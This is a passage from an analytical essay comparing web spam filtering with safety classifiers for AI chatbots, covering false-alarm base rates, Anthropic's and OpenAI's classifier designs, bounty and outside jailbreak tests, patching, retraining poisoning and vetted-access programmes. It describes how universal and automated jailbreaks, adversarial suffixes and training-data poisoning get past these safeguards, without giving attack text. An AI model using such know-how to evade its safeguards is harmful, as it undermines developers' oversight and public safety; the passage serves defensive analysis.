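Making the filter ten times better puts the spammer out of business, even though ten emails still get through. It also cuts the expected damage from the other attacker by about nine tenths, a large benefit, but the remaining $100 million is still far too much to accept. This attacker won't stop when attempts lose money, because the aim is to do damage. Premise 3 therefore applies to the spammer because each attempt costs almost nothing, and to the other attacker because they value success so highly that it can justify expensive attempts.

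One reply is that a catastrophe would also take more than one success. Sharma and colleagues argued that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, and Cunningham and colleagues likewise judged attacks on eight questions. If a project needs $n$ correct answers in a row and each is correct with probability $a$, the chance that all of them are correct is $a^n$. The accuracy figures from the science test give a rough idea of what happens over eight answers:

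| | Accuracy per answer | Chance that all eight are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asked normally | 74.2% | 9.2% |
| Milder attack | 49% | 0.33% |
| More damaging attack | 32.3% | 0.012% |

The milder attack reduces accuracy on a single question by about a third, but it makes eight correct answers in a row 28 times less likely. By this argument, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may still be useless to the person who found it.

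The calculation assumes that the attacker can't tell which answers are wrong. If they can, and ask each question up to three times, the chance of getting all eight correct answers under the milder attack rises from 0.33% to about 32%. This estimate treats each try as independent, although a model often repeats its mistakes. Novices are the least able to check an answer about biology. Experts can check much more, but probably need the model's help less. Repeated questions also give the developer more chances to notice the attack.

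Getting past the classifier doesn't become harder with each question in the same way, because an attacker who has a universal jailbreak may be able to use it for the whole project. The reply therefore depends mainly on the loss of quality, and it weakens if better models reduce that loss.

It is also weaker for hacking. An attacker may need only one working exploit, and can check whether it works on a test machine. But many hackers, like spammers, want money, and may give up if a safeguard makes an attack cost more than it earns, even if some attempts would still succeed.

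### Who gains more from extra computing power

Both sides can spend more on computing, so the cost of evasion also depends on which side benefits more from doing so. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models as classifiers, for example to recognise spam or to judge which of two answers was less harmful. Automated attacks then searched for short strings of text that changed the verdict when added to the input.

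The defence was adversarial training, in which the researchers attacked the classifier, added the successful attacks to its training data and trained it again. On the spam task, this extra training cut one attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%, using only 0.001% as much computing as the model's original training.

For a model of any given size, though, the attacker gained more from extra computing. Howe and colleagues measured how much the attacker had to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. The relationship was roughly

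$$A \propto D^{s}, \quad s<1$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computing and $D$ is the defender's. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. When both sides doubled their spending, the attacks succeeded more often.

Larger models benefited more from adversarial training, and the researchers suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will cost more than defending it. Without adversarial training, size wasn't a reliable defence. On the spam task, one model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

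The training also worked best against attacks similar to those used in it. Larger models were more robust when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the input to just before the end, but no model reliably resisted text added at the beginning. Spam filters also became less effective whenever spammers switched to a new trick.

These models were small by current standards, so the prediction about larger ones is quite uncertain. The strongest attack also used the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial chatbot can't see, so they would probably have to spend more to get the same result.

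The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to pay. The defender trains a classifier once and can use it in millions of conversations, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every input. That would favour the defender even if an extra dollar helped the attacker more than the defender. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it and share it for free until the defender notices and retrains the classifier.

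## Retraining, layered classifiers and the price of false alarms

A developer could make attacks harder by tightening the filter, but according to premise 4, a tighter filter also stops honest users. How many it stops depends on how rare dangerous requests are and how often the classifier makes mistakes.

### One dangerous request in 100,000

Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches it but also blocks some of the 99,999 harmless ones.

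| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked for each catch | Chance that a blocked request is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.38% | 380 | 0.3% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 2% |

Anthropic reported the two lower rates for successive generations of its classifiers. Even at the lowest, 50 of every 51 blocked requests are harmless.

A real classifier also misses some dangerous requests. If they make up a share $b$ of the traffic, and the classifier catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the number of harmless requests blocked for each catch is

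$$\frac{f(1-b)}{rb}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a classifier that catches 80% of dangerous requests, this comes to about 62.

Web spam is so common that a spam filter can make far more mistakes than a safety classifier and still be useful. Ntoulas and colleagues' best filter wrongly flagged 1.3% of legitimate pages, but spam made up 13.8% of their collection, so about ten of every eleven pages it flagged were spam. Dangerous requests are much rarer, so a safety classifier with the same error rates would block about 1,560 harmless requests for each dangerous one it caught.

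Whether that is too many depends on what is at stake. A false alarm usually wastes a few minutes of a chatbot user's time, which is much less harm than a false accusation of cheating can do to a student. If the one dangerous request might have helped somebody build a biological weapon, blocking 1,000 harmless ones to stop it could be worthwhile. The base rate alone therefore doesn't prove premise 4. The developer also has to keep its customers, and someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would run into about 73 false alarms a year at a false alarm rate of 1%, 28 at 0.38% and four at 0.05%.

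Those averages hide how much more the safeguards affect some users than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards blocked, and 55.56% when those questions counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions. The same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result across all of Vals AI's tests by only 0.22 points. A chemist would have run into the safeguards far more often than a lawyer, who might never have noticed them.

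### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples written by a language model. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of written rules for what the classifier should allow and block. On chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. Software created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invented new attacks. The researchers added harmless material collected from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like.

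The main advantage of generating training examples from written rules is speed. Ntoulas and colleagues had to judge 17,168 pages by hand before they could train a spam filter, and such a filter can't be trained to catch a new trick until spammers have used it. Sharma and colleagues could change a rule and generate new examples. The rules about permitted content mattered as much as the prohibitions, because without them the classifier refused too much.

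At each token, the output classifier estimated the chance that the finished answer would be harmful. If $z_s$ is its raw score at token $s$, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts a score into a probability, the estimate at token $t$ by the end of training was

$$p_t=\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s)$$

This is the highest probability so far. It suits a system that can't resume an answer after stopping it, since one high score is enough to stop the answer.

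To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent over 3,000 hours on it. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak. No submission answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and none answered more than five in full detail. Many of the higher-scoring submissions mainly exploited flaws in the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points for their length. One apparent success came from a software bug that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer.

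The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, it would block about 44,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it caught, too many for a product anyone could sell. So Sharma and colleagues built an improved version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used unfamiliar methods, whereas the model alone refused 14%.

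The two best-known results, 3,000 hours of failed attacks and 0.38% extra refusals, describe different systems. Participants in the bounty programme attacked the prototype, while the 0.38% was measured on the improved version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% figure also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true rate could easily have been 0.25% or 0.55%.

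Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate when they used larger models, more training examples or more kinds of rewording.

### Exchange classifiers and cheap first stages

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade, but it needed 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now processed every answer.

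The company cut the cost by splitting the work into two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can give that stage a low threshold for flagging. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The two stages together therefore cost about 43% as much as running the better classifier on everything, with 33 points from the first stage and 10 from the second. The first stage made up 77% of the total, so any large further saving had to come from there.

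The researchers found that saving in work the guarded model had already done. As a language model reads and writes, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up, much as an early spam filter added up a weight for each word. If $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $w$ for the weights and $c$ for a constant, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

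$$p_t=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w\cdot a_{t-k}+c\right)\right)$$

Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from setting off the alarm. For one medium-sized open model, the probe would take about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would take about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Each example used to train the probe had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless sentence. A simple training method would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that sentence, because half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

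On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as the better of the separate classifiers, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If it marks an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Anthropic ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the separate classifier, and the system flagged about 50 for refusal.

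### Comparing the four designs

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each design by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions, with rewards that eventually reached $35,000. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows how much extra computing each design needs, on a scale where the oldest design is 100.

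| Design | Weaknesses found | Test queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Extra computing | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two separate stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

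The final design clearly costs the least, but its lead in security is less certain because it is based on finding only one weakness in 198,000 queries. At the two-stage system's rate, that many queries would have turned up 1.7 weaknesses on average, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the oldest, which is better evidence of progress. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions along the way.

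Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the new designs, since Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final design refused slightly more than the two before it, and the probe mainly saved money.

These differences matter less than a footnote in the paper, which reports that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters had found no attack that got that system to answer all eight questions, so their failure to find one for the final system, in an estimated 1,736 hours, is weak evidence that experts would also fail.

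These results weaken premise 4 without refuting it. With any given classifier, the developer still has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. But Anthropic reduced both by building better classifiers, which also need less computing, so checking all traffic is practical. Anthropic still launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin in biology.

### OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes much the same arrangement. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained to reason about safety rules determines whether to block the answer. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read activations. When these detect possible harm, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check before blocking it or letting it continue. If the second check clears a false alarm,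 an honest user has only a short wait.

On a deliberately hard set of examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of the biology cases it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. These figures are hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't give false-positive rates for the same tests, and a system that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but can cause friction for honest users. Those users can easily retry on a weaker model.

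The trade-off also appears in the models' own refusals, which OpenAI tests with the classifiers switched off. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmless biology requests that the model did not refuse rose from 69.6% to 98.9%, while the share of severely dangerous requests that it handled safely fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. Many users would consider that a good trade, but even a small drop may matter for biological weapons.

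OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to *Path to Astra*.

### What outside testers found

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tested four leading models in July 2026 with jailbreaks assembled from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on each model, then 500 that experts had chosen.

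| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and are lower bounds, since the testers found nothing. The results show that developers can stop many known techniques if they put in the effort. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on the input, the output and the model's reasoning, so that one can catch what another misses.

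FAR.AI's test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are the attacks premise 2 is about. The omission matters because the test also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although experts from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already found one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, that jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI gave the experts. CybersecAsia reports that they found it in a matter of hours.

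GPT-5.6 did little better when the same institute tested it. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks, apparently without making it less capable. The testers had help that a criminal wouldn't get, including the exact wording of the rules and the safety model's reasoning about each request. Even so, experts with time to study a system can find ways past it even if it blocks everything on a list of known techniques.

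### Who reviews the uncertain cases

Search engines also sort pages in stages. SpamBrain handles most pages automatically, and Rijo quotes Google saying its staff tackle the rest manually. If SpamBrain left even one in a million of its 40 billion daily spam pages to people, they would have to check 40,000 a day. Reviewers can get through more pages by judging whole sites at once, and they can take days over a difficult site because it will probably still be there.

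A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so a person can't make the first decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both send uncertain cases to a second model. People can review flagged requests afterwards, but there may be too many. If a company receives 100 million requests a day and flags 0.05% of them, it has 50,000 to review, of which about 1,000 would be dangerous at the base rate used above. At five minutes each, checking them all would take over 500 full-time reviewers, who would spend 98% of their time on harmless requests. OpenAI instead reviews accounts. Those above a risk threshold get a more thorough automated review, and only some of them go to a person.

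A milder penalty can also make false alarms less harmful. In 2012 Google began demoting whole sites for manipulative links. In 2016, according to Rijo, it switched to ignoring the links instead, so a mistake no longer lowered the ranking of an honest owner's entire site. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model can limit the harm of a false alarm in the same way.

Google's updates to SpamBrain have taken up to 27 days to roll out. A search engine can tolerate a few weeks of extra spam, but an AI company needs to respond faster after a serious jailbreak.

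### What a patch covers

Sharma and colleagues expected people to find more weaknesses in their classifiers and recommended patching them quickly. One method is called rapid response. When a jailbreak gets through, a language model writes many variations on it, and the company trains the classifier on the original and the variations. The aim is to block many similar attacks after discovering one.

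It is hard to tell from the companies' reports how large a family of attacks each fix blocks. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on special-purpose chips searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found got past all the safeguards in 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and in 0% after OpenAI did further work on the safeguards. But the 0% applies only to that attack, and the 99% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5's new classifier applies only to one technique. OpenAI also fixed the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

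Timm and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They rewrote public jailbreaks before using them, because companies tend to patch the exact text that circulates while the underlying idea still works. Grok was repaired unevenly. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the newer model had about as many as before or more. OpenAI tests each new model on the jailbreaks it has already collected, which is a sensible way to keep old attacks from coming back but can't reveal new ones.

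Rapid retraining also depends on examples that attackers haven't tampered with. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers who corrupt about 1% of the training data can make the retrained classifier block many harmless requests or miss many real jailbreaks.

Somebody also has to report the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds such jailbreaks.) An email provider can learn about missed spam from millions of annoyed recipients, but a person who gets forbidden help from a chatbot has no reason to complain.

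### Is each attack more expensive than the last?

If every round of repairs made the next jailbreak much harder to find, most attackers might eventually give up. Early results from the UK institute looked promising. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time the institute's experts needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, presumably the roughly 40-fold improvement mentioned in UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The experts still broke every system they tested. Davies also found that more capable models were hardly any more resistant, so the gains probably came from work on the safeguards.

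Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. Four attacks on the oldest of its four designs got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two later designs, so Cunningham and colleagues could give times only for less successful attacks. Those on the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours, and the only one on the final system took 30 hours. The attackers reported these times themselves.

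Times like these also leave out testers who searched and found nothing. One tester found a weakness in the final system after 30 hours, but it was the only one found in about 1,736 hours of testing by the whole group. Queries per weakness is a better measure because it includes the unsuccessful searches. It roughly doubled from about 53,000 for the oldest design to 113,000 for the exchange classifier, barely changed at 114,000 for the two-stage system, and rose to 198,000 for the final one, though that last figure depends on a single discovery.

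Automation can lower the cost of an attack again. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (Davies et al., UK AI Security Institute) describes an automated attack that cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5. Those figures exclude months of development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. But someone who has built such a tool can reuse it for a few hundred dollars, at least until the model's developer finds a defence. Both companies have since added measures against this attack.

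One company's repairs also don't protect its competitors' models. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs more than 240 times as much for Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5. Someone who could get the same help from either model would use Grok, so Anthropic's extra protection matters mainly for tasks that weaker or less guarded models can't do.

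## Judging the source instead of the text

A filter can also consider where a text comes from. Search engines have done this since the 1990s by counting links, on the theory that a page is probably worth reading if other good pages link to it. Links from other people's pages are harder for spammers to manipulate than the text of their own.

### PageRank and link farms

PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, scores each page according to the scores of the pages that link to it. If $N$ is the number of pages on the web and $\omega(q)$ is the number of pages that page $q$ links to, the score of page $p$ is

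$$r(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)}+\frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

The sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$. The factor $\alpha$ is usually 0.85, so each page divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to. The last term gives every page a small minimum score, even if nothing links to it.

Spammers exploited that minimum with link farms, which are sets of pages that exist only to link to a target page. Each farm page has the minimum score and passes 85% of it to the target, so 1,000 farm pages raise the target's score to 851 times the minimum. If the target links back to all of them, its score rises to about 3,070 times the minimum. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) describes another tactic, in which spammers trade links with each other.

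PageRank resisted spam less well than people originally expected. Their expectation rested on the fact that a small change to the links in one part of the web has little effect on the scores, but pages cost almost nothing to make, so spammers could make very large changes.

### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving the starting score only to sites that a person had checked. Their formula is

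$$t(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)}+(1-\alpha)\,d(p)$$

where $d(p)$ is the same for every checked site, adds up to 1 across them, and is 0 for all other sites. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Trust fades with distance because 15% disappears at each link. A page also splits the trust it passes on, since people tend to choose links less carefully when a page has hundreds of them.

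Suppose an expert has checked a university's page, which links to a library and a hobby forum. The only link to a spam shop comes from a farm page. The table gives PageRank as a multiple of the minimum score and TrustRank as a fraction of the university's. The last column shows the scores after the spammer also posts a link to the shop on the forum.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after the forum post |
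|---|---|---|---|
| University (checked) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Library | 1.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Forum | 1.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Spam shop | 1.85 | 0 | 0.361 |
| Farm page | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PageRank ranks the shop first. The shop's TrustRank is zero, and would stay zero even with a million farm pages, because no path leads from the university to those pages. But a single forum post linking to the shop would give it almost as much trust as the library has. If the forum already linked to nine other pages, the shop would get only a tenth as much, or 0.036.

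Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites indexed by the AltaVista search engine by August 2003. To choose which sites to check, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which finds sites whose links lead to many others. The top of this list was full of spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory to make their sites look like useful collections of links. The researchers dropped sites that no major directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178. They accepted only sites run by an identifiable organization, such as a government agency, a university or a company.

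They then sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The first group had only 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They inspected 50 random sites from each group and could use 748 of the 1,000, of which 135 were spam. Almost 20% of the second group was spam, as was half of the ninth and tenth groups. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups had virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average.

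These percentages are rough, because each PageRank group's figure comes from at most 50 sites and the same researcher judged both the starting sites and the test sample. TrustRank was much less useful further down the list. In its top ten groups, 86% of the sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and 45% of the good sites ranked below those groups. About 13 million sites (43%) had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave an honest new site among them the same score of zero as a spam site.

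### How spammers acquired trust

To beat TrustRank, a spammer needs links from sites that already have trust. The easiest way to get one is to post it on an unmoderated message board. The spammer can also build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to the spam. Other sites link to the manuals in good faith, which passes trust to the spammer.

Spammers can also buy links, or hack a reputable site and add links to their own pages. Some buy expired domains because many sites still link to them. Others rent space on a reputable site, so that a page of casino offers, for example, appears under a newspaper's address.

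Google has dealt with these methods one at a time. According to Rijo, SpamBrain has been able to detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on since December 2022. In March 2024, Google added rules against abusing expired domains and other sites' reputations.

The newspaper earned its reputation, and so did the expired domain's former owner. A search engine can therefore measure a site's reputation correctly and still be wrong about who is using the site now.

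### Ignoring bad links instead of punishing sites

In April 2012 Google launched Penguin, which lowered the ranking of whole sites that had manipulative links. Google refreshed the list of affected sites only from time to time, so an owner who had removed the bad links still had to wait for the next refresh. In September 2016 Google announced that Penguin would update its data continuously and devalue spam "rather than affecting ranking of the whole site" (Illyes, 2016, *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi*, the Vietnamese edition of the announcement). A site could still fall when its bought links stopped counting, but only to about where it would have been without them.

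At first sight this is a weaker deterrent. Suppose some links cost $100 and would bring in $300 of extra income if Google counted them. If Google recognises them with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty worth $F$, the buyer's expected profit is

$$300(1-p)-pF-100$$

For any $p$, a larger penalty makes buying links less attractive. But Google has to be quite sure before it imposes one, because a mistake could ruin an honest business. Anyone could also buy bad links to a competitor's site to get it punished. Wrongly ignoring a link does much less damage, so Google can do that on weaker evidence.

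Suppose Google is sure enough to impose a $500 penalty on only 20% of bought links. The buyer then makes $40 per link on average. If Google instead ignores every link it suspects, including 80% of the bought ones, the buyer loses $40 on average. Ignoring links is the better deterrent in this invented example only because Google catches four times as many of them. Ignoring links also works on spammers with disposable sites, who hardly care about a penalty.

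Illyes gives no figures on whether people bought fewer links after the change. Google's staff could still penalize a site by hand, and Search Engine Roundtable advised site owners to keep using Google's tool for disowning bad links in those cases.

### Vetted access for biology and security

AI companies also have reason to look beyond the text, because honest and dishonest people can send the same request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about such a toxin could come from a drug company or a poisoner. In August 2026, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic has since introduced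 a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

Checking who is asking can greatly reduce the odds that a user means harm. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 means harm, and a check accepts 1% of those applicants and 90% of the rest. Only about one in 90,000 accepted applicants means harm, so the company can reasonably answer requests from them that it would refuse from strangers. If the check accepted half of the applicants who mean harm, the figure would be about one in 1,800. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how hard the check is to fool.

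Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals its most capable models "with fewer interruptions from our cyber safeguards". Since October it has had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
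| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also has to show a record in its own name, such as public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a record can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

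Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Its biology safeguards still apply to approved security professionals.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who could further prove they were defenders. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one can still use ChatGPT and lose only the special access, just as Penguin since 2016 has taken away only the extra benefit.

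OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says its checks help "distinguish credible, well-governed life-sciences users from actors without a legitimate scientific need". An applicant must belong to an organisation whose mission fits the research, and may use the models only for purposes OpenAI has approved. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and name someone to watch for insider threats. It must also cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over misuse of its access, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

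An account's behaviour can also provide evidence that isn't in any single request. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic cut off several users whose work looked like it might have been bioweapons research, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide, which cites the *New York Times*. The users had got around geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon. The concealment doesn't prove bad intent, since honest researchers in a blocked country might also hide their location, but it gave Anthropic a reason for suspicion that didn't depend on interpreting the biology.

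### Stolen, borrowed and rented accounts

Most of the tricks that spammers used to acquire trust would also work on a vetting programme. The companies' rules address several of them:

| Trick in web search | Equivalent with a language model | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Buying links | Faking or buying credentials | Evidence that Anthropic can check in a public registry or with the issuer |
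| Hacking a reputable site | Stealing an approved account | Physical passkeys at OpenAI, short-lived access keys at Anthropic |
| Taking over an expired domain | Using the access of someone who has left, or of a company with new owners | Notice to OpenAI of important changes, and controls on insiders |
| Renting space on a reputable site | Using the model through an approved company's product | Separate approval from Anthropic for each service |

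Anthropic is particularly strict about rented access. An approved firm's staff can apply to use Claude on security work for a customer, but the customer may receive only the finished work. A product that lets customers type their own prompts can't get approval yet.

A signal about the source lasts only if it is hard to acquire. Links from farm pages failed as a signal because anyone could make thousands of them. A false identity backed by a registered company, certified staff and a year of history is much harder to build, and an applicant whom Anthropic rejects has to wait seven days to try again. At one application a week, an attacker would need almost two years to make 100 attempts, while someone testing a classifier could make as many in a few minutes.

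An identity must also be hard to replace, or the threat of a ban will hardly deter its owner. Someone who loses an email address can create another in a minute. A security firm that loses its access may also lose customers, and it can't easily replace its name and record. Losing a bank hurt spam sellers more than losing a web address for the same reason.

Trusted status must also be hard to transfer. A spammer can buy an expired domain in an afternoon and get links that may have taken ten years to earn. A passkey on a physical device makes it much harder to use a stolen password from another country, but it doesn't stop an approved person from typing in someone else's questions. That is one reason the companies also monitor approved accounts.

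None of this would deter an approved person who planned a single catastrophe and didn't care about losing access afterwards. The companies therefore still need classifiers and monitoring for people they have vetted, and they have to base the limits on how much harm one such person could do.

### Privacy and exclusion

A company that vets its users has to learn a lot about them. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its security programme to look for misuse, and people may review exchanges its software flags. The records could include details of unfixed vulnerabilities, which would be valuable to a thief. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models can keep that exemption. Anthropic is also developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, but a freelance researcher probably won't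 qualify.

The requirements that make trust hard to gain also keep out some honest people. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A good testing firm that opened six months ago may not have enough of a record, just as an honest new website may have no links. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by giving applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest of their application.

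Some organisations may be unable to qualify because of their location or customers. Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company considers whether somebody could divert the model's abilities or compel an organisation to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but a hospital's security team cannot change the national laws that might compel it to hand over access.

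OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. The company's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and is also open only to selected institutions.

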